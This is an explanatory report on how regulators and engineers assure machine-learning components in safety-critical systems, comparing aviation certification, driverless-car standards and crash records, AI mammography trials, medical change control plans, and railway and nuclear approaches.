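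Regulators also need process records to interpret test results. Suppose developers train 1,000 networks, each of which misreads 10% of images, test them all on the same 1,000 images and keep the best. If the networks' errors are unrelated, luck alone will give the winner a measured error of about 7%. A regulator could not detect this from the finished network and its test score without a record of how the developers chose it. The regulator could avoid the problem by testing the final network on images that the developers have never had, but somebody would have to collect those images and provide process evidence that they represent real use.

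The two sides are closer than the argument suggests. The FAA's list overlaps heavily with EASA's objectives on performance, generalisation, robustness and data. EASA also prefers applicants to concentrate on the frozen model and rely as little as possible on the training tools. Applicants need to qualify those tools only if they want to count the training process as evidence. The disagreement still matters because companies that sell in both markets may have to prepare two sets of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the cost could keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether.

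### What the limit on levels A and B leaves unsolved

For a function with few inputs and a trusted reference, learning assurance recovers much of the lost evidence. Developers can show that the data cover the whole operating range, measure the error on new cases and confirm that the aircraft runs the network they trained. Applicants again have a route to approval, although they must still negotiate much of it case by case.

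Aviation's response recovers much less of what engineers used to know about the inside of a system. No objective restores the link from each requirement to the part of the design that fulfils it, or produces a list of failure modes before the system enters service. Recording data in flight helps investigators build such a list afterwards. Regulators have accepted these gaps at levels C and D, and have avoided the decision at levels A and B by excluding learned components.

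The rule of three suggests that EASA's limit is in a sensible place. If a network's errors lead directly to the failure in question, and engineers have to demonstrate the acceptable rate by testing alone, they need 300,000 failure-free hours at level C, which 100 test units running around the clock could complete in about four months. The same units would need 34 years at level B and more than 3,000 at level A. EASA doesn't justify its limit this way, but the test times show why engineers can't simply scale up evidence that is adequate at level C.

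The limit conflicts with some of the industry's larger ambitions. EASA's first roadmap projected that large airliners might fly with one pilot by 2030 and none by 2035. A computer that replaces a pilot must perform some functions whose failure would be catastrophic. If the limit remains, engineers will have to write those functions conventionally, or design the aircraft so that a wrong output from a learned component can't cause a catastrophe, for instance by using the runtime monitors ASTM describes.

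EASA may be preparing to relax the limit for systems that make flying safer overall. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the draft third concept paper, the agency proposes a credit for applicants who can demonstrate such a benefit. A special EASA board could then lower the required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. A function that now needs level B could drop to C, where EASA already accepts learned components. This would be the first time a regulator accepted weaker evidence about how a system might fail because of stronger evidence that it prevents accidents.

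## How have road vehicles been assured?

Learned components already steer and brake cars on public roads at speeds where a mistake can kill, whereas aviation regulators keep them out of functions whose failure could destroy an aircraft. No US federal agency has to approve these components before companies use them on public roads. Much of what outsiders know about their safety comes from crash records, which accumulate only after the cars are on the road.

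### From written rules to a learned trajectory

Driving software was originally modular. One module detected vehicles, people and lanes in the sensor data, another predicted where the road users would go, and a planner chose a path using hand-written rules. The first module was usually a neural network, but engineers could inspect the objects it detected and read the planner's rules. An end-to-end system instead uses a network, trained as a whole, to turn sensor data into a trajectory or directly into steering and braking commands. If the car swerves, engineers may not be able to trace the swerve to a missed object or a faulty rule.

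Tesla made this change in 2024 with version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a person has to supervise. According to its release notes, a single end-to-end network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of code. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, has explained the motive with the example of a car that can avoid a large puddle only by entering the oncoming lane. Writing a rule for that choice is hard, but people make it all the time, so a network can learn it from them. Elluswamy says the network can also output objects and road edges for engineers to inspect. Tesla tests new versions in a learned simulator, he says, but the main check on the road is the human driver.

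Waymo runs taxis without drivers, so it can't rely on that check. In December 2025 it described a large learned model that combines camera, LiDAR and radar data, predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories. Waymo trains the model's parts together, but they exchange human-readable objects and road layouts as well as learned numerical representations. A separate layer on the car validates each trajectory. This layer resembles a runtime monitor, but Waymo says it receives some of its signals from the learned model, so both may miss the same pedestrian.

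### A benchmark that simple rules won

Learned planners don't always drive better than written rules. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues compared the two in 2023 on nuPlan, a benchmark built from more than 1,200 hours of recorded city driving. One of their baselines was a formula for following the car ahead, which traffic researchers had published in 2000. When both cars are moving at the same speed v, it sets the acceleration to

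a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

where a is the maximum acceleration, v₀ the desired speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the desired gap. Take a = 1.5 m/s², v₀ = 15 m/s, v = 10 m/s and a desired gap of 17 m. With a gap of 20 m the car speeds up very gently, at 0.1 m/s², and with a gap of 12 m it brakes at 1.8 m/s².

The formula alone scored 76 out of 100 in simulated driving. A planner with no learned parts scored 93 by using the formula to generate 15 candidate trajectories at different speeds and lane positions, simulating each one for a few seconds and choosing the best. A small network predicted what the human drivers had done better than any other planner, but it scored only 50 when it had to drive. Its small errors took the car off the human driver's path and into situations that weren't in the recordings.

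The rule-based planner was helped by receiving the correct positions of all the other vehicles and by choosing among candidate plans with a score much like the benchmark's own. Learned planners have since matched its result, some with a rule-based check that selects among their proposals. In 2024, some of the same researchers built harder scenes, such as a crashed car blocking the lane, and neither kind of planner could get through them safely. The benchmark is stronger evidence against judging planners by how well they copy people than for returning to written rules.

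### What each standard adds

Carmakers have four main standards for assuring safety. ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a bug in the code. Engineers score each hazard for its severity (up to 3), how often the car is in a situation where it matters (up to 4) and how hard it would be for the driver to control (up to 3). A total of 10 requires the strictest development level, D, and a total of 7 requires the least strict, A. For example, a fault that makes the car brake for no reason might score 3 for severity, 4 for frequency and 2 for control, because an alert driver can often override it. The total of 9 means level C. In a driverless car nobody can override it, so the control score rises to 3 and the function needs level D.

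A network can miss a pedestrian in dark clothing even when every part of the car works as designed. ISO 21448 (2022) covers such hazards. Developers have to look for conditions that trigger mistakes, such as glare, and reduce the risk from known dangerous situations. They also have to search for unknown ones, though they can never show that the search is complete.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both standards to AI components. Developers set safety requirements for the component, work out what the training and test data must contain, check the trained model and monitor it after release. This process is similar to EASA's learning assurance in aviation and leaves the same gap in traceability.

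UL 4600 (2020), from the US standards organisation UL, asks for a safety case covering the whole vehicle and how its operator runs it. It sets no maximum crash rate, but it requires measurements that would reveal a false claim in the safety case. If the case assumes that the car stops for 999 of every 1,000 school buses and the measured figure on the road is 990, the developer has to correct the safety case, even if nobody has been hurt.

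### Self-certification, type approval and the UN regulation

US law doesn't require any of these standards. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety rules, which cover brakes, lights and crash protection in detail but don't include a driving test for software. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, can investigate afterwards and order a recall. Some states, including California, also require permits for driverless cars.

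In Europe, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, and countries that belong to a 1958 United Nations agreement recognise each other's approvals. That system works well for headlamps, which an inspector can measure. For automated driving, the countries first had to agree on what an inspector should examine.

For automated vehicles, regulators settled on a safety case and an audit of the manufacturer. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum voted for a regulation that requires manufacturers to show that their automated driving systems pose no unreasonable risk, and to run a safety management system (Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The evidence must include credible simulation, track tests and real-world tests, and monitoring continues after launch (S&P Global's *UN forum adopts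 global safety framework for automated driving systems*). The forum also adopted a parallel technical regulation under a separate agreement, whose members include countries such as the United States that don't use type approval.

The type-approval regulation, numbered 185, is not yet in force, although news reports called the rules adopted. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the agreement's members on 30 July, and it becomes law after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027. The FIA, the international motoring federation, describes the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) as the beginning of a framework rather than "the definitive validation of this technology". That description is fair, because the value of a safety case depends on how well the authority can find its flaws.

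### Waymo's record over 271 million miles

Waymo has the longest public record of driverless operation. Its own comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The benchmark is the crash rate of human-driven passenger vehicles on the same kinds of road in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and counts its crashes regardless of who caused them.

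| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Rate per million miles, Waymo and human | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 and 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 and 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 and 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

The crash counts are calculated from the reductions that Waymo publishes. The intervals are based on the Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of rare events. Treating the human crash rate as exact makes little difference to them because human drivers cover so many more miles.

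The choice of human benchmark affects the result more than chance does. People don't report roughly a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it reflects average driving rather than how well a careful person can drive.

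The gain varies with the type of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. The difference is smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 169 for human drivers and 88 for Waymo, probably because a car can do less to avoid being hit from behind.

Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of the comparison in a peer-reviewed journal (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*). The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) handled unreported crashes differently, by reading the companies' crash reports up to December 2024 and judging whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 736 crashes involving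 several companies' automated cars, only 22% met that test, even counting doubtful cases.

Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Its rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval 60–75%). Crashes with a known, nonfatal injury were 81% less common (68–89%), which agrees well with Waymo's own figure. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was 3% higher than the human one.

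Teoh and colleagues also point out that nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which biases the comparison because there were fewer people to injure. This can't account for most of the gain, because in Waymo's data crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as injury crashes, and they don't depend on whether anyone is inside.

The IIHS analysis is independent, but it relies on crash reports and mileage from Waymo. Other companies don't publish enough mileage for anyone to calculate their crash rates. Waymo's record is also weak evidence of how safe other designs are. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of an open-source driverless system, which showed only 6 of 14 basic driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average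 human driver.

### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because, it says, it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. The IIHS data give a rough idea of how far short it is. Human drivers in the study had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had 1.1 in its 50 million miles. It had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of having none.

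At the human rate, 271 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. Waymo had three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, and any number of them could have been fatal. If none was, a fleet no better than human drivers would have had about a 1 in 400 chance of a record this good, which is strong evidence of an improvement. If all three were fatal, the chance would be 15%, which is weak evidence. Even these figures may overstate the evidence for an improvement, because a far larger share of the human drivers' crashes in the IIHS study happened on fast roads, where crashes are more likely to kill.

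It seems likely that a car that avoids most serious crashes also avoids most fatal ones, especially since it doesn't drink or speed. Waymo also reports that in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But Waymo ran these simulations itself. They also include only crashes that people caused, so they can't reveal a new kind of fatal crash that only a learned driver would cause.

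### Failures found on public roads

Tesla's record is harder to judge because a person supervises FSD, so the crash statistics measure the driver and the system together. Of NHTSA's several open investigations, the one closest to a recall concerns poor visibility and covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA identified nine crashes, one fatal, in conditions such as glare or airborne dust. In the crashes it reviewed, the system either didn't detect that its cameras were impaired or didn't warn the driver until just before the impact. This can happen without any component failing, so it is the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 describes. The agency upgraded the investigation in 2026 and was still asking Tesla for information in July.

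There may be more such crashes. Carscoops reports that Tesla said it could not identify them consistently because of limits in its data and labelling.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a second investigation, which covers about 2.9 million vehicles and concerns violations of traffic law. It began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries (Carrier Management (2025)). In six cases a Tesla entered an intersection against a red light, sometimes after stopping completely, and collided with another vehicle. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there. This fix is reassuring only if engineers know why the network failed at that intersection and not at others like it.

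In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported three more fatal US crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot or FSD was engaged, according to filings with NHTSA. The system didn't necessarily cause the crashes, and redactions make it hard for outsiders to find out whether it did. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two other fatal crashes in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons they stopped from the public reports. Type approval gives an authority the evidence but doesn't necessarily make it public, and the file behind the system's Dutch approval is sealed too (Popa, 2026).

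In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because they sometimes drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The school district in Austin had recorded at least 19 cases that school year, some of them after Waymo's first attempt at a fix. Cameras on the buses revealed the problem, which didn't appear in the injury statistics because nobody had been hurt.

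### Can a crash record replace a safety case?

Some people think Waymo's record justifies rapid expansion. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, argued in the *New York Times* in December 2025 that doctors stop a clinical trial early when a treatment is clearly working, and that the data on driverless cars have reached that point. On this view, it matters little that nobody can explain the network, because doctors have also used effective drugs without knowing how they worked.

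Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the drafting of UL 4600, thinks a lower average crash rate isn't enough. He argues that a company must also avoid shifting risk onto particular groups, such as pedestrians, and keep its cars from driving in ways that would count as negligent in a person, since both problems can occur even when the average falls.

Waymo's data address one of Koopman's points. Injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists, so there is no sign that passengers have been made safer at the expense of these groups. The school bus incidents support Koopman's other point, because a human driver who repeatedly passed stopped buses would lose their licence, however few crashes they had.

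The drug comparison also fails because a drug stays the same after its trial. Waymo's 271 million miles combine many versions of its software, and the company keeps changing the software and taking it to new places, including freeways and cities with snow. At more than 4 million miles a week, the fleet has a crash with a serious injury about once every five months. If an update made such crashes ten times as common, there would be one about every 16 days. The statistics would reveal the problem fairly quickly, but only because people had been badly hurt. Engineers therefore need a reason to trust an update before they release it.

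Waymo agrees with its critics that its crash comparison doesn't establish that a system is "safe enough". It says it makes that judgment before each release, through its safety framework and safety case. The crash record then serves as a test of whether the judgment was sound.

A safety case needs to be tested against the driving record, because the people who write it can overlook the same situations as the people who designed the car. Waymo's process missed the school bus problem. But 271 million miles with so few serious crashes are much better evidence that the process usually works than any document could be. Outsiders can't check the argument for the next version, because Waymo has published its methods and acceptance criteria but not the full evidence for each release. No federal rule in the United States requires Waymo to show that evidence to a regulator before the software goes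 on the road.

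## What have medicine, railways and nuclear power done?

Medical researchers can randomly choose which patients a learned model helps to treat, then compare the two groups. This gives stronger evidence than Waymo's comparison of its cars with human drivers it didn't choose. Railways and nuclear plants can rarely run such trials, and they mostly keep learned models out of the functions that prevent accidents.

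### Breast screening before deep learning

Radiologists check mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, for early signs of cancer. Since the late 1990s, computer-aided detection software has marked suspicious spots for them. In *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning*, Ribli, Horváth and colleagues (2018) explain that the older programs measured features that specialists had designed by hand, and a learned classifier then judged each spot from those measurements.

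The FDA approved the technology in 1998, and Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying more for it in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Nine years after approval, NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) described a study of 429,345 mammograms. With the software, clinics recalled 32% more women for further tests and performed 20% more biopsies, but did not clearly find more cancers. For every cancer the software marked, radiologists had to consider about 2,000 false marks.

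Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists read with detection software and 129,807 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Radiologists who read mammograms both ways found a smaller share of the cancers when they used the software (83% against 90%), perhaps because they paid less attention to places it hadn't marked. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about that result because it comes from a subgroup.

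An English randomised trial was more favourable. In *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), one radiologist with the software found 198 of 227 cancers and two radiologists without it found 199, though the single reader recalled slightly more women for further tests (3.9% against 3.4%). European programmes normally use two readers, so the older software could already have halved their reading, and a learned system has to improve on that.

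### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI-supported procedure. A commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious spots, and radiologists were told to look at the images before displaying the marks.

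If exactly a tenth of examinations need two readings, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 readings instead of 2, a saving of 45%. The actual saving was 44%.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, added the main result, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. (The false alarms and interval cancers in the table are calculated from the published figures.)

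| | With AI (53,043 women) | Two radiologists (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's preset criterion, which was to rule out an increase of more than 20%, but it doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

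The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain some of the difference. Many of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, in which case the women gained an earlier diagnosis. Some might never have caused problems, and treating those would harm the women. Reassuringly, 53 of the 76 were invasive, and the AI group had no increase in the least aggressive early type. Only longer follow-up could show whether fewer women die.

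The trial used one brand of X-ray machine, 16 radiologists and four sites in one part of Sweden. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites two non-randomised studies in which AI raised detection by 17% and 18%, so the benefit probably isn't limited to those sites.

The results also come from version 1.7 of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. But the share of interval cancers given the top score stayed at about 45%. The newer version looks at least as good, but nobody has repeated the trial with it.

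### Judging a treatment by its results

The trial could measure Transpara's benefit without anyone explaining how it recognises a tumour. A regulator that accepts drugs whose workings are unclear, such as lithium for bipolar disorder, can accept an opaque network on similar evidence of benefit. Aviation's process-based rules make accepting such a network much harder.

This approach only works if someone measures the outcome, and regulators often don't require that for software. Manufacturers bring most AI devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which seldom requires a randomised trial. Computer-aided detection spread across the United States for years before large studies found little benefit. A regulator that strictly followed medicine's principle would have asked for those studies first.

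### When the hospital changes

A model that works well at one hospital may not work as well at the next. The best-known example is an early sepsis model from Epic, which supplies hospitals with electronic patient records. The model used each patient's records to calculate a risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it by 2021, when Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

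Researchers checked the scores from Epic's sepsis model for 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. A patient with sepsis scored higher than one without it 63% of the time, whereas Epic had reported 76–83%. At a typical alert setting, the model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Epic and the researchers had defined sepsis differently, so the move to a new hospital doesn't explain the whole gap. Epic later overhauled the model, so these figures don't describe its current product.

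The model was also a fairly simple weighted formula, not a deep network. Its weights were as easy to print out as the rule lists Rudin recommends, but hospitals couldn't tell from them how well the model would work on their patients.

Google found a similar problem in time by testing its mammography system without letting it affect anyone's care. On old mammograms from five British screening services, the system found 54% of cancers, compared with 44% for the first radiologist, counting cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a live trial run at 12 sites then revealed a distribution shift, so the researchers had to recalibrate the score at which the system recalls a woman.

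A small shift in scores can greatly change how many women the system recalls at such a threshold. Suppose healthy women's scores follow a bell curve and the system recalls the top 5%. If a new X-ray machine raises every score by half a standard deviation, the system recalls about 13% at the same threshold.

A hospital would notice that kind of change within days, because it can count recalls. An increase in missed cancers is much harder to detect. A service that screens 20,000 women a year would expect about 31 interval cancers at MASAI's rate, and would wait up to two years for all of them to appear. If the system got worse and the number rose by 30%, there would be about 40, an increase that could easily happen by chance. Services would have to pool their results to notice the problem sooner.

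### Change plans agreed in advance

Hospitals and manufacturers can correct for a shift by retraining or recalibrating the model, but a significant change to a medical device normally needs new FDA approval. To avoid repeated applications, a manufacturer can ask the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the original device. A 2022 law gave the FDA explicit authority to accept these plans, though the agency had already allowed some (Al-Faruque, 2026, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*).

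The FDA's final guidance for AI devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Under it, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they could have. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can release those changes without another application.

Regulators from several countries published similar principles in August 2026. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) requires changes to stay within the device's original purpose. The manufacturer has to set numerical pass marks beforehand and have a way to avoid releasing a version that fails them. A plan can also include automatic updates, or different updates for different hospitals. Two hospitals might then run different models under the same product name, so a trial at one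 would be weaker evidence about the other.

Fibresolve, a system that helps doctors diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has already been through this process. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* reports that the retrained version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity thresholds as the original, on patients whose data had not been used in training. It also had to do no worse than the previous version within subgroups of patients.

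The fixed pass marks are important because "no worse" in such tests usually means "worse by no more than a small margin". If that margin were 2 percentage points and each version were compared only with the one before, accuracy could fall by 10 points over five updates, even if every update passed. The fixed marks protect Fibresolve's overall accuracy against this, but accuracy for a subgroup might still fall.

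Change plans set out what evidence a new version needs before release, which Waymo's crash record doesn't show. Only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 had such a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

The FDA's broader guidance on AI devices has been a draft since January 2025. It covers the whole life of a device, including plans for detecting changes in the data after release (*From Bench to Bedside*). The agency gave it second-tier priority for fiscal 2026, MedTech Dive reported. For fiscal 2027, the agency moved it to the top tier, along with a first draft on generative AI (models that produce text or images), according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). In August, the FDA (2026) had asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor generative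 devices.

### Safety integrity levels

Factories, railways and power plants rely on automatic functions that prevent accidents, such as a valve that closes when the pressure in a tank gets too high. IEC 61508, the general international standard for such electronic systems, gives each function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The SIL is based on how much the function has to reduce the risk, whereas aviation bases its assurance levels on how bad a failure would be.

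| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

Suppose the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once every ten years, and the owner will accept a burst once every 5,000 years. The valve can then fail in at most 1 in 500 pressure rises, which puts it in SIL 2. Engineers could demonstrate this, by the rule of three, with 1,500 realistic pressure rises and no failures. For a function in continuous use at SIL 4, they would need at least 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years.

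As in aviation, engineers calculate failure rates for hardware and follow prescribed methods for software, with stricter methods at higher levels. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions artificial intelligence only as a way of correcting faults, and advises against it from SIL 2 upwards. That advice was not written with today's neural networks in mind, but the standard's other methods assume a design that people can review, so they are hard to apply to a neural network anyway.

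The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) is meant to fill the gap. It classifies each use of AI partly by how far existing safety standards can cover the technology. In class I they cover it fully, in class II engineers have to add other methods to make up for what is missing, and in class III no known methods are enough.

The second is what the AI does. At usage level A, it is part of the safety function, such as a network that stops a factory press when it detects a hand. At level B, engineers use it only during development, for example to tune a conventional flight controller. At level C, it can affect safety indirectly, and at level D, it is separated well enough to have no effect on safety.

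This classification helps engineers decide where the difficult work is, but a technical report doesn't set requirements for a product to meet. ISO and IEC planned to include requirements, guidance and worked examples in its successor, the technical specification TS 22440.

### Railways

Europe's railway software standard, EN 50716, replaced two older standards in 2023. One of them, EN 50128, had advised against AI for fault correction at every safety integrity level. EN 50716 still expects engineers to trace requirements through the design to the code, and gives them no established way to qualify a trained network for a safety function.

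Railways can manage without a learned model because conventional signalling already keeps trains apart. It is also designed to fail safely. If a track circuit loses power, for example, the signal turns red and trains stop. A learned model would have to match a very good safety record and would bring little benefit.

Railway signalling generally doesn't detect a person or a fallen tree on the line. Drivers watch for these now, so a driverless train on an open line would need a system to do this, probably a learned one. From 2022 to 2024, Siemens and its partners in the German project safe.trAIn worked on how to build a safety case for such a system on regional trains.

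A train's long stopping distance limits what any detector can do. At 160 km/h and a braking rate of 0.7 m/s², a train needs about 1.4 km to stop. A camera that recognises a person at 500 m can make the collision less severe but can't prevent it. A driver faces the same limit, so a fair test would compare the detector with drivers rather than with perfect safety.

### Nuclear power

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of the United States, Britain and Canada jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper sorts uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the system does without a person. A program that suggests maintenance dates to an engineer needs far less evidence than one that operates a pump by itself. The regulators expect existing nuclear safety principles to apply to both. They also want designers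 to consider the whole system around the AI, including the people who use it, so that the plant stays safe when the AI is wrong.

The paper offers principles and doesn't approve any particular product. In practice, AI use has begun with paperwork. In 2025 Pacific Gas and Electric was introducing Neutron Enterprise, a generative AI system from Atomic Canyon, at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. Staff use it to search the plant's technical documents, and it has no control over the reactor. It probably belongs at level C in TR 5469, because a worker given an outdated procedure could make a mistake.

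### Why the responses differ

These industries differ mainly in whether they can run trials, whether a person can check the output in time, and what happens when the model fails.

| Use | Trial of real outcomes | Human check | Safe stop | Containing a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading mammograms | Affordable | At least one radiologist reads every image | Return to two radiologists | A mistake affects one woman at a time |
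| Sepsis alerts | Affordable | Staff decide on treatment, but may ignore frequent alerts | Return to ordinary monitoring | Staff can still notice a missed case |
| Detecting obstacles from a driverless train | Real obstructions are rare | Too little time | Yes, but over a long distance | Signalling still prevents collisions between trains |
| Shutting down a reactor | Impossible for severe accidents | Often too little time | Yes, but the fuel still needs cooling | Several independent safety systems |

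Breast cancer is common enough for a trial of 106,000 women to detect a difference, and those women were attending screening anyway. For nuclear reactors, US regulators use a benchmark of one case of core damage per 10,000 years of operation. To show by experience alone that a new protection system met this benchmark, all of the world's roughly 440 reactors would have to run with it for about 68 years without an accident.

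The mammography system's role also limits the harm it can do. If Transpara gives a cancer a low score, one radiologist still reads the images. When the software failed completely, as it did for 342 women in the trial, two radiologists read the images as usual. However, a radiologist who sees the score isn't a fully independent check, because a low score may make them less careful. MASAI measured the combined performance of the radiologists and the software, so its results include any such effect, which a test of the software alone would not have measured.

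Trains and reactors both have a safe stop, but something has to trigger it. Conventional equipment can do so when a measured quantity such as pressure or speed passes a limit. In those cases a learned model can run the process while the conventional system protects it, as in the Simplex architecture. Conventional equipment cannot recognise a child on the track, so the learned model would have to trigger that stop itself. Railways could test the model on trains that still have drivers, much as Google tested its mammography system in British clinics, but they would have to stage most of the obstructions.

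## Is a better system with weaker evidence safer?

Railways and nuclear plants rely on conventional equipment to prevent accidents, because people understand how it works and how it can fail. This is a good reason only if they do understand it, and people have sometimes failed to understand even certified equipment.

### What people missed in engineered systems

Many robots find their position by matching LiDAR scans to a map, usually combining the result with IMU readings in a Kalman filter. Rønning, Saqib and Wąsowski (2026), in *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry*, tested four engineered filters of this kind, one of which used LiDAR alone, on 67 recordings. On the 12 easy recordings, the three filters with an IMU had typical errors of 9 to 23 cm, too small to raise concern. But the covariances the four filters reported were between a hundred and ten million times too small, which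 means their standard deviations were about 10 to 3,000 times too small. The region that should have contained the true position 90% of the time almost never did. In an urban tunnel, one filter's error reached kilometres while its reported uncertainty was centimetres.

The cause is visible in the formula. One of the filters, Fast-LIO2, matches about 5,700 points in each scan and treats each point as an independent measurement with a standard deviation of 3.2 cm. If a third of the points fix the position in each direction, the standard deviation in that direction is

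3.2 cm / √1,900 ≈ 0.7 mm

The real error on that recording was about 6 cm. Averaging many points removes independent errors, but a calibration mistake or a distorted map shifts every point together. The formula also ignores how badly a scan fits the map, so its result can't show when the filter is lost. The researchers tried allowing for a shared shift in each scan, but this worked only if they assumed shifts of 1.1 m, and the scans showed shifts of about 4 mm. They concluded that the missing uncertainty builds up in the map.

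An engineer who chose one of these programs over a learned model because its uncertainty came from a formula would have made a bad choice, though these are research programs, not certified navigators. The uncertainty estimates of the learned network on DiDi's bicycles matched its actual errors well, but that test was easier because it used short stretches of familiar motion.

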